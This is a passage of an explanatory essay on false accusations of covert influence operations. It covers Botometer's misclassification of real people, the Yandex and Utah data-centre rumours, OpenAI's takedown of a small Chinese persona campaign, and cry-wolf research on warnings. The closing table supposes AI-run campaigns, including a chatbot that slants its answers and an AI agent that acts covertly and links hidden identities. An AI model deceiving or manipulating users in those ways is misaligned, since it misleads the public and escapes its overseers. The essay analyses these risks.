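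Jones won by about 22,000 votes after several women accused Moore of sexual misconduct toward them when they were teenagers. The campaigns and their allies had spent tens of millions of dollars, so a $100,000 project probably did not decide the race.

People who thought the followers were Russian were right that the accounts were fake, but if the internal report is accurate, they blamed the wrong country. Being more wary would not have helped them, because the operators had chosen clues that wary readers would look for. Someone who had learned from 2016 to watch for Russian names was easier to fool than someone who had never heard of the Internet Research Agency. As with the FBI's COINTELPRO, the evidence that corrected the mistake came from inside the operation, in this case more than a year later.

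Morgan's company, New Knowledge, had written a report on Russia's 2016 operation for the Senate Intelligence Committee, which published it days before the Alabama story appeared. The story gave anyone who wanted to dismiss the report an excuse, even though the operation it described was real.

### Automatic bot detectors

Bot-detection software might seem fairer than human judgment because it has no political preferences. Many of the news stories and most of the academic studies that counted bots on Twitter relied on one such tool, Botometer. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) tested it on accounts that certainly belonged to people, using the most common threshold, the midpoint of the tool's scale.

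| Accounts tested | Date | Share flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the U.S. Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the U.S. Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
| Nobel Prize winners | May 2019 | 12% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| UN Women staff | May 2019 | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's results for Congress improved so much because its developers had added those accounts to its training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement would not carry over to ordinary users. The tool also missed many real bots, including 60.7% of those in one public collection.

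These errors can make bots seem far more common than they are. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and the tool flags 12% of people (its rate for Nobel Prize winners) and 39.3% of bots (its rate for that collection), it will flag about 1,188 people and 39 bots. A researcher who counts every flagged account as a bot will report that 12.3% of the accounts are bots, when the true figure is 1%. Only about 3% of the flagged accounts are bots.

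One study found that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of German political parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same threshold, the share was 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, spaced evenly through the list. Across all their tests, they inspected hundreds of flagged accounts and did not find one "social bot", which they define as an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion. The accounts belonged mostly to ordinary people, many of whom showed no trace of automation.

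They also object that the method lets researchers find as many or as few bots as they expect, because lowering the threshold increases the number they find. A fixed threshold doesn't solve this, since the right threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to measure.

Gallwitz and Kreil's inspections show that the tool flagged many real people. They are weaker evidence that there were no covert accounts among the flagged ones, because a careful operator's account would also have looked ordinary to an inspector. The inspections also predate ChatGPT, and an inspector today would have less reason to trust fluent, varied writing as a sign of a human author.

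The errors also weaken the earlier evidence about public suspicion. Elmas and Assenmacher et al. both used Botometer scores to estimate whether people had suspected the right accounts. If constant posting misleads both the public and the tool, they will agree more often than either is right.

### The strikes on Yandex

Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, a technology company best known for its search engine. Within a day of the third strike, X users were claiming that accounts supporting Germany's far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Trump and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet. If the accounts had really stopped when the data centres did, it would have been strong evidence that somebody was running them from Russia. Six of the most popular posts making this claim had 6.3 million views between them, according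 to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

The most common evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, the program that reads web pages so the search engine can list them. The crawler stops when Yandex goes offline, and it has nothing to do with social media accounts. One post with 674,000 views put Reform UK's logo beside the chart and said the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

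Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a different chart, which showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then by 56%. The chart listed no source or platform. He added that the drop would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day, reporting in its headline that pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed.

Graphika already tracked these communities, so it could compare the Sunday of the third strike with the one before.

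| AfD-related communities | October 4 | October 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1.4% |

Over the previous 11 weeks, the number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so even a real drop of 30% would not have been unusual. The number of accounts is more useful. If a tenth of them had depended on Yandex's servers, the count should have fallen by about 100, but it fell by only 15. Graphika found no notable decline in the other communities either. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking ones, where people are more likely to use Yandex.

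The comparison shows that the promised evidence did not exist, but it doesn't prove that every AfD account is genuine. Russian operators could use servers elsewhere, and a handful of accounts could have vanished without affecting the totals. Graphika published its check on October 13, two days after the third strike. It was able to work unusually fast because it had recorded normal activity before anyone made the claim. The posts named few individuals, but they told millions of people that a large part of the other side was not real.

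### Kevin O'Leary's accusations in Utah

The American dispute over data centres is harder to judge because there was a covert Chinese operation, but the best-known accusation had no connection to it.

In May 2026 officials in Box Elder County, Utah, approved the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data-centre campus. Hundreds of people protested. The leading investor, Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*, claimed that more than 90% of the protesters had been paid and bused in. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no evidence and that the *Salt Lake Tribune* disputes the claim in its reporting. In an interview O'Leary said China was the only adversary that would want to stop America from developing AI.

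An opinion that suits China is only weak evidence of Chinese involvement. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, cites an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. If every foreign agent opposed them too, learning that someone is an opponent would multiply the odds that the person is an agent by only 1.6 (100 ÷ 61). An accusation by the cautious public in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 6.

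O'Leary soon said on Fox that his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". He named them as Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates. He also promised to publish a tax filing, Form 990, which he called "irrefutable", FOX 13 News reported. Neither kind of evidence could easily prove his point, because outsiders can't normally see the IP addresses behind other people's social media accounts, and the public version of Form 990 usually leaves out donors' names.

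According to the non-profit's spokeswoman, O'Leary said it had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found no sign of that money. The documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The group at first found the claim so absurd that it made a joke fundraising video with a hammer and sickle.

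On June 25, more than six weeks after his first accusation, O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China funded the two organisations or three people he had named. He later confirmed to FOX 13 News that he had received a legal demand letter before posting the correction. The next day the Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo told viewers that Fox News Media knew of no evidence for the claim either (Media Matters, 2026).

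In July the founder of Alliance for a Better Utah, a founder of Elevate Strategies and both organisations sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation. The plaintiffs say O'Leary attacked them in at least 10 media appearances, and that they lost money and faced threats to their safety (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled*). No court has ruled on the claims. O'Leary's lawyer calls the suit a "cash grab" and says the organisations used his remarks to raise money. Another Utahn has brought a similar case (KSL, *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*).

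Banta (2026) reports in *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims* that O'Leary now argues no "reasonable viewer" took his statements as fact. At least one Utah senator had believed them, and in June apologised for sharing them, saying "I was duped".

The accusation also targeted the wrong people. The two founders say they played almost no part in organised opposition to the project, though Alliance for a Better Utah has supported legal challenges to it. O'Leary still agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

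### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

In one of his videos, O'Leary used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute promotes cryptocurrency and American AI infrastructure. Sam Lyman, a former speechwriter for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wrote the report, according to Domino Theory. The report attributes the influence to Chinese and Russian state media, American non-profits that receive money from a businessman in Shanghai, and the foundations of European billionaires.

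Most of this is not covert influence. Chinese state media publish under their own names, and the report relies heavily on public tax records and lists of grants. "None of this is hidden," it says. The report shows that money and messages crossed borders, but not that they caused local opposition or that a foreign government directed that opposition.

For instance, the report traces $1,255,000 from the foundation of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, one of more than 230 groups that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. Two members of Congress proposed a moratorium 107 days later, and the report treats the speed as a sign of coordination. But organisations that sign a joint letter are coordinating in public, and the grant doesn't show that Wyss paid for the signature. The report also says that 12 groups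 opposed to data centres have received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Most of those donors were Swiss, British or Danish, so their donations aren't evidence of Chinese involvement.

The strongest part of the case concerns the businessman, Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing organisations. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that groups in his network coordinated with each other and produced material close to the Chinese government's positions. If Chinese officials were secretly paying for or directing that work, it would be covert influence through real people, which U.S. prosecutors also alleged in the Tenet Media case. Citing one unnamed source, Crozier (2026) reported in June, in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, that a grand jury was investigating Singham.

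The Bitcoin Policy Institute acknowledged in May that prosecutors had charged no group in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do certain political work for a foreign government to disclose it to U.S. authorities. Even a conviction would be weak evidence about the people who protested in Box Elder County.

### A real operation with almost no audience

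On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls their campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators seemed to be social media staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese, asked for comments in English and posed as Americans.

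Their message was that data centres were driving up household electricity bills. The operators asked for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's reporting about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power companies to have enough electricity available in future. Fake accounts posted the cartoons and comments on X, often with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. The campaign drew little or no response. OpenAI rated it Category One on the Breakout Scale and found no sign that it spread beyond its own accounts.

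OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it needs data centres, but it did not conclude that China had created the opposition. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations.

The story returned on August 27, when X said it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Around 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". That is one account in a thousand, so the bot farm was mostly used for other things. Walker's headline nevertheless said China was "secretly fueling" America's anger, although she called the home-grown opposition "very real" in the article. Elon Musk owns X and has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

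X did not name the accounts, but it published screenshots. Darren Linvill of Clemson noticed the hashtag #capacityauction in them and searched an archive that keeps posts from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. X had probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers.

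Linvill found that each account had posted two or three times before its suspension, but he searched for only one hashtag and may have missed other posts. If all 200 accounts posted three times, they made 600 posts. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by September 1, more than 5,000 for each of those posts. Far more people heard about the operation from X than could have seen its posts.

The hashtag and the cartoons also match OpenAI's description from June. X was probably describing, at least in part, the operation OpenAI had already exposed, and a reader who saw both announcements could easily have counted two operations.

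The operation can't explain the growth in opposition. The posts Linvill found had stopped before the University of Pennsylvania's survey in February and March, and opposition rose 12 points, to 61%, between that survey and the next. A Gallup poll in May had put opposition to local data centres at 71%.

The operation doesn't support O'Leary's accusation either. Many of its posts were about electricity prices in a region that doesn't include Utah, and they appeared months before the county approved his project. His accusation came before OpenAI's report, but it did not lead OpenAI to the accounts.

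This episode gives mixed support to the view that false alarms hide real campaigns. Months before O'Leary and others began accusing local activists, X had suspended the accounts that Linvill found, so the false alarms could not have protected those accounts. If anything, a tiny real operation later made a much larger imagined one easier to believe. American politicians, companies and headline writers spread that belief, which had the effect of perception hacking even though the operators made no boasts.

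### Other evidence of foreign interference

Some analysts still see a serious threat. The security company Alethea studied the debate over American data centres in the first half of 2026 and found pro-Kremlin accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian media all spreading criticism of them. According to Alethea, foreign actors find a contentious subject and repeat what people are already saying about it. Alethea warns that if nobody stops them, they could stall permits and create "radicalized opposition". The *New York Times* based a July article on its analysis.

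Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, accepts that Alethea's individual findings are correct but objects to grouping them together. In nearly all the examples, foreign outlets or accounts reposted, translated or reframed work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea replied that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods because they don't need to. It also told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

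Alethea is right that a covert operation can use true material, so posts that repeat good journalism could still be part of one. It is more useful to ask whether the people behind an activity hid their identity, whether a government directed them and how many people they reached.

| Activity in the data-centre dispute | Identity hidden? | Government direction | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" posts | Yes | Probably Chinese provincial governments, through a contractor | Almost none |
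| Chinese and Russian state media stories | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Groups funded by Singham | Funding partly public; ties to Beijing disputed | Alleged, with no charges by May 2026 | Not measured |
| Facebook pages such as "Indiana Life" | Yes | None known | 44,000 followers for that page |
| The two Utah organisations | No | None known | Local |

The Facebook pages probably reached more Americans than the Chinese posts did. "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life" posed as local pages and repeatedly criticised data centres, but people in Bangladesh ran them, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Graphika found similar pages and told WIRED that they may exist only to make money. Similarly, many accounts posing as American on X look more like cross-border fraud than foreign political influence.

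Pro-AI industry groups cited these pages as part of their case against China. Their other examples included X accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland. The groups admitted to Axios that they could not say how many of the posts China or its proxies were behind. A location in Poland is poor evidence that China directs an account, especially since the post the groups cited from there was based on an American executive's remark.

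Graphika had followed the data center debate across several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek says in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans are leading the conversation. Apart from the Facebook pages, she mentions one possible exception, a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that comments on many social issues and occasionally on American technology companies.

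A larger operation could still exist. In June, Linvill told NPR that his team hadn't found much, but that he couldn't rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers. Journalists did expose one secret influencer campaign in this debate, but it was run by Build American AI and promoted warnings about Chinese AI. OpenAI considers the small operation it reported important because it shows which messages Chinese operators are testing, and a failed test could precede a better attempt.

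### Official investigations and warnings

These reasons would justify a search for covert payments and fake accounts. Some of the official response went further.

In early June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. On June 10, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. In his letter, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), he accepted that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs, but wrote of the groups Singham funds that "various investigations have found that the Chinese government is the network's ultimate paymaster".

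The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report uses the same phrase, "ultimate paymaster", and attributes it to a Delhi police document in a case about an Indian news site. Senator Cotton's letter presented this police accusation as a finding of several investigations. Cotton may have had other sources, but his letter named none.

In September, after Linvill's findings were public, President Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. The same week, the Justice Department reminded the public of the penalties for secretly acting as a foreign agent. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the reminder as being about undisclosed work for foreign interests.

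Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reads the warning as a threat to AI's opponents. He quotes language about people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" and notes that the warning mentions public demonstrations. But it did not name any protest, and he infers the connection with data centres from the timing of Trump's posts.

On September 23 two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to investigate. They alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organisations and social media against American data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Tax investigators can examine bank records that neither O'Leary nor NPR could see, so they might find any hidden sponsor. They could also spend months investigating organisations whose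 only link to China is that they oppose the same data centres.

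## Do false alarms make people and investigators miss the real one?

False alarms could hide a real campaign in two ways. People who hear many of them may stop responding to warnings. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied this "cry-wolf effect" for decades, mostly outside politics. Investigators may also run out of time before they reach the true report, even if they take every report seriously. That risk depends largely on how many reports arrive and how quickly investigators can check them.

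### Cancelled shocks and tornado warnings

In the 1980s Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, warned people in his laboratory that they were about to receive a painful shock, then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each false alarm made the warnings less credible. The warnings lasted three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Breznitz noticed that most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so later warnings could rarely change their minds.

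People also seem to respond less often when fewer of the alarms are true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* describes an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true, depending on the condition. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If students can't tell true alarms from false ones, a student who responds to half of them will miss about half the real emergencies. Readers who treated the cautious public's accusations this way would respond to fewer than 1 in 100.

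Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About three in four American tornado warnings are false, and ignoring a true one can be fatal. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). From 1986 to 2004, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The study measured casualties rather than survey responses, but it can't show that the victims had ignored a warning.

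Forecasters later became more reluctant to issue warnings. A specialist quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that their skill hadn't changed but their threshold for warning was higher. Forecasters raised fewer false alarms, missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover, as we would expect from a higher threshold alone. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by trading one for the other.

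Surveys disagree about whether false alarms change what people do. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. Where the false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18% lower. The researchers urged caution about this result, which they believed was the first direct evidence of its kind. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

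In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the share of a county's warnings that were false nor its total number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. After a false alarm, 58% of participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. However, the average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning was false. Because so few participants lived in counties with accurate warnings, the surveys could easily have missed a moderate effect.

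Fatigue doesn't always build up with each warning, either. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* describes Brenda Mackie's research in Australia, where warning fatigue made people pay less attention to bushfire warnings. The fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on.

### How often a good alarm should be wrong

An alarm can be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. The details that follow are from LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The 388 students made 60 decisions each. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of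 freezing was at least 20%. A computer that followed this policy recommended salting on 45 nights. The temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of those nights, so 64% of its recommendations were false alarms.

Other participants received advice based on different thresholds. When the computer recommended salt only if the chance of freezing was at least 30%, the false-alarm ratio fell only to 60%, and trust, compliance and decision quality did not change significantly. At a 40% threshold the ratio was 53%, but the computer recommended salt on only 7 of the 18 nights when it froze, down from 16 under the best policy, and participants followed the advice less closely. Telling people the probability of freezing worked better than changing the threshold, improving both their decisions and their compliance.

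This experiment covered false-alarm ratios of only 53% to 68%, so it can't show how people would react to accusations that are wrong more than 99% of the time. But it suggests that warnings about influence operations should state how likely they are to be right. Takedown reports already do this in words when they call an operator "likely" Chinese, though a number would be harder to misread.

### Warnings that nobody confirms or corrects

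LeClerc's participants saw the actual temperature after each decision. People in Carnation, a small town below a large dam in Washington State, also learned quickly when an alarm was false. The dam's siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents, but nobody came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Others drew the opposite lesson. The director of a centre for older people said the experience had left her organisation better prepared.

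People rarely find out whether an accusation of covert influence was true. They get somewhat more feedback on tornado warnings because they can look outside, but Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false. As a result, people misjudge how often the warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' participants guessed that about 39% of the warnings in their area were false, less than half the true figure. In both studies, people's guesses were almost unrelated to the actual share of false warnings in their county.

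Because readers can't see an accuser's record, a bad record may reduce their trust less than the laboratory experiments suggest, and a careful investigator may gain little trust from being right. Readers may instead believe the accusations they like.

Official tornado warnings also differ in that they all come from the same agency, so a mistake counts against the next warning, while accusations of covert influence come from strangers, senators, newspapers and platforms. Readers might learn to ignore strangers who call accounts bots and still believe a detailed takedown report, or they might come to distrust everyone who makes such claims. We can't infer from the tornado studies which is more likely. The Hamilton 68 emails hurt other researchers too, so some distrust probably spreads.

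False accusations may also cause more resentment than false weather warnings. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Some of the second group spoke of being lied to. Someone whose political side has been called a foreign operation will probably see the accusation as that second kind of false alarm, because the accuser had something to gain.

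Lim and colleagues found that people felt much more relief and gratitude after a tornado warning proved false than during the warning. But a protester whom an investor wrongly calls a Chinese agent has no reason to be grateful. People also have less reason to keep responding to warnings about fake accounts than to tornado warnings, because ignoring a true warning about fake accounts seldom harms them in a way they would notice.

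Failing to warn can also damage trust. Nautilus describes an experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which participants decided how much to spend on protection against extreme seasons. Participants whose forecast often raised false alarms spent less than those with a more accurate one, while those whose forecast often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they were warned, because they stopped trusting its predictions of safe seasons. If platforms missed many operations that later came to light, readers might also stop believing them when they report finding nothing.

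### When investigators can check only some reports

In the earlier example of a million accounts, 1,000 are covert. The cautious public makes 100,500 accusations, of which 600 are right, and the more suspicious public makes 250,550, of which 800 are right. Suppose investigators have time to check 10,000 accusations and pick them at random. They would find about 60 covert accounts among the cautious public's accusations (10,000 × 600 ÷ 100,500) and about 32 among the more suspicious public's. The table shows how many they would find with more or less time, and includes the strict public, which makes only 1,059 accusations.

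| Accusations checked | Strict public | Cautious public | More suspicious public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 | 6 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 597 | 319 |
| 200,000 | 60 | 600 | 639 |
| All | 60 | 600 | 800 |

Extra suspicion helps only if investigators can check more than about 188,000 accusations, three quarters of those the more suspicious public sends them. Below that capacity, the time spent on additional false alarms outweighs the benefit of the additional hits.

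A team that can check 10,000 accusations would do best with a public somewhere between strict and cautious. If people with the same sensitivity flagged about 1% of innocent accounts, they would also flag about 21% of covert ones. The team could check all of the roughly 10,000 accusations and find about 210 covert accounts. The best level of suspicion therefore depends on how many investigators there are. If some people grew tired of false alarms and stopped reporting weak cases, this team would find more covert accounts. Closing detection teams, as the U.S. government has done since 2024, has the opposite effect, because an equally suspicious public then makes more reports than the remaining investigators can read.

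These figures exaggerate the harm if investigators can trace a whole network from one account. Suppose the 1,000 covert accounts form 20 networks of 50, and the accusations fall evenly across them. The 60 accounts found with the cautious public would lead to about 19 of the networks, and the 32 found with the more suspicious public would lead to about 16. The number of networks found would fall by about a sixth, while the number of accounts found directly falls by nearly half. Tracing works less well against an operation that keeps its accounts separate.

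### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Computer security specialists faced the same problem with software that raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking into a system. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that, contrary to what people had thought, the false alarm rate limits how useful such software can be. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) give the example of a system that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers one or two intrusions, each of which leaves about 10 records. One security officer deals with the alarms.

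On a day with two intrusions, 20 of the million records are evidence of a break-in, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Suppose the software catches every intrusion record and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and 20 true ones, so 98% of the officer's alarms will be false. For half the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only 1 in 50,000 of the other records. Axelsson's later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, says the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

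By the same arithmetic, catching more real cases does little for the precision of public accusations. If the cautious public caught all 1,000 covert accounts instead of 600, its precision would rise only from 1 in 168 to 1 in 101. If it still caught 600 but wrongly accused 0.1% of innocent accounts instead of 10%, its precision would rise to 3 in 8. Campaigns that urge people to be more vigilant aim to catch more real cases, but they usually also make false alarms more common.

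Ignoring all the alarms would make the software useless, so security staff need a way to choose which ones to investigate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal. Waiting might also work for many suspicions about social media accounts, since a covert account that keeps posting gives investigators more evidence. It would work much less well in the week before an election.

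### Counting accusers

Investigators can start with the accounts that the most people have accused, rather than picking reports at random. To see how much this helps, suppose that five people judge every account separately. Each catches 60% of covert accounts and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent ones, the same rates as the cautious public as a whole in the earlier example.

The chance that all five accuse a covert account is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. For an innocent account it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. About 78 covert accounts and 10 innocent ones will receive five accusations, so nearly nine in ten of the accounts at the top of the list will be covert. Investigators who work down the list can check every account with at least three accusers and still have some of their 10,000 checks left. They will find about 685 covert accounts, more than 11 times as many as by picking reports at random.

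If each person instead has the more suspicious public's rates (80% and 25%), the investigators will find about 565. The extra suspicion still does harm, but much less than before, because an accusation made by all five separate people is good evidence even when each of them accuses too readily.

All this depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose 2% of innocent accounts express an opinion that all five people dislike, and each person accuses 90% of those accounts. They accuse other innocent accounts a little less often than before, so the overall false alarm rate doesn't change. All five people now accuse about 11,800 of the same innocent accounts, more than the investigators can check.

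| How investigators choose 10,000 checks | Cautious people | More suspicious people |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 32 |
| Most accusers first, separate mistakes | 685 | 565 |
| Most accusers first, shared dislike of 2% of innocent accounts | 65 | 255 |

When people are cautious, the shared dislike removes almost all the benefit of ranking. More suspicious people do better here because they unanimously accuse more of the covert accounts, and investigators check only unanimous cases. Even so, the investigators find fewer than half as many covert accounts as they would if those people made separate mistakes. They also spend nearly all their time checking innocent people with unpopular opinions.

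Real accusations seem to have moved towards the bottom row. Assenmacher and colleagues found that before 2017, the number of accusers was somewhat related to how bot-like a Twitter account was, but that the relationship almost disappeared afterwards, when accusations had become more political. People can also copy each other's accusations or organise to report an opponent, in which case the number of accusers measures how popular the accusation is.

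Investigators could reduce the problem by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. If two of the five people share the disliked opinion and accuse those accounts only 10% of the time, all five will accuse about 146 of the accounts instead of about 11,800. But this would also protect covert accounts that pose as members of their audience's side.

### Pearl Harbor

The best-known study of true warnings lost among others is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which asks why Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 came as a surprise. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, the United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Wohlstetter called this mass of incomplete and conflicting information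 "noise", and concluded that analysts could not pick out the true signals from it.

Earlier signs of an imminent attack had also come to nothing and lowered America's guard, so the cry-wolf effect and an excess of information both contributed to the failure. Another problem, which fewer false reports would not have solved, was that American planners found it hard to believe Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

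A later book, *Constructing Cassandra* by Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn, puts more weight on what analysts are willing to believe. As *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)* summarises it, analysts need hypotheses to separate signals from noise, and those hypotheses depend on the culture and identity of the group they work in. Analysts can then disregard a report because nobody in the group thinks the event it describes could happen, even when there are few other reports.

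Facebook's two-year delay in finding the Internet Research Agency's advertising purchases fits this reply better than it fits Wohlstetter's account. False reports about Russian advertisers aren't known to have obscured the records, and Facebook apparently hadn't thought to search them for a foreign influence campaign.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* revisits Pearl Harbor to analyse the choice between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more. An analyst's decision depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving and on whether the signals are independent. Ten reports that repeat one source deserve little more weight than one report, and five accusers who share a prejudice likewise give an investigator little more evidence than one.

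### True warnings that people dismissed

The best-known exposures of influence operations don't clearly show a cry-wolf effect, in which people dismiss a true warning because earlier ones were false. The White House's weakened warning in 2016 came before the public had heard many false alarms about Russian bots. Belogolova lost time to mistaken tips at Facebook, but she did not name an operation that her team missed as a result.

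The scandal over fake Russian accounts in Alabama comes closer, because it gave people an excuse to dismiss New Knowledge's report on Russia's real operation. But critics who disliked the report's conclusion might have dismissed it anyway, perhaps by calling the evidence fake (the "liar's dividend"). People already disagreed strongly along party lines about Russian interference in September 2018, months before the Alabama story appeared.

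The lack of a clear case doesn't show that such dismissals are rare. People who ignore a warning seldom record why, and if the operation goes undetected, nobody learns that the warning was true. Researchers can count the damage from a tornado that strikes after a warning, but a covert network that an overworked analyst never investigated looks like any other group of accounts. Platforms hold the best evidence, because after taking down a network they could check whether users had reported its accounts months earlier and what happened to those reports.

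## What changes when AI runs the campaign

In most of the exposed operations that used AI, people still chose the targets and ran the accounts, while AI helped with writing and office work. If AI takes over more of the campaign, different people will hold the evidence. The table compares three forms an AI-run campaign could take. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step.

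| Form | What the public could see | What only logs would show | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many AI-run personas on social media | Posts and profiles | Shared logins and the prompts behind the posts | The platform has the logins. The AI company has the prompts, unless the operator runs its own model. |
| A widely used chatbot that slants its answers | Their own conversations and the answers to test questions | Hidden instructions, changes in training and the pattern across all users | The company that runs the chatbot |
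| An AI agent that acts covertly without instructions to deceive | The accounts, messages and files it leaves online | Its reasoning, and the link between its identities | Whoever runs the agent, and sometimes the company that supplies the model |

### Personas that don't repeat themselves

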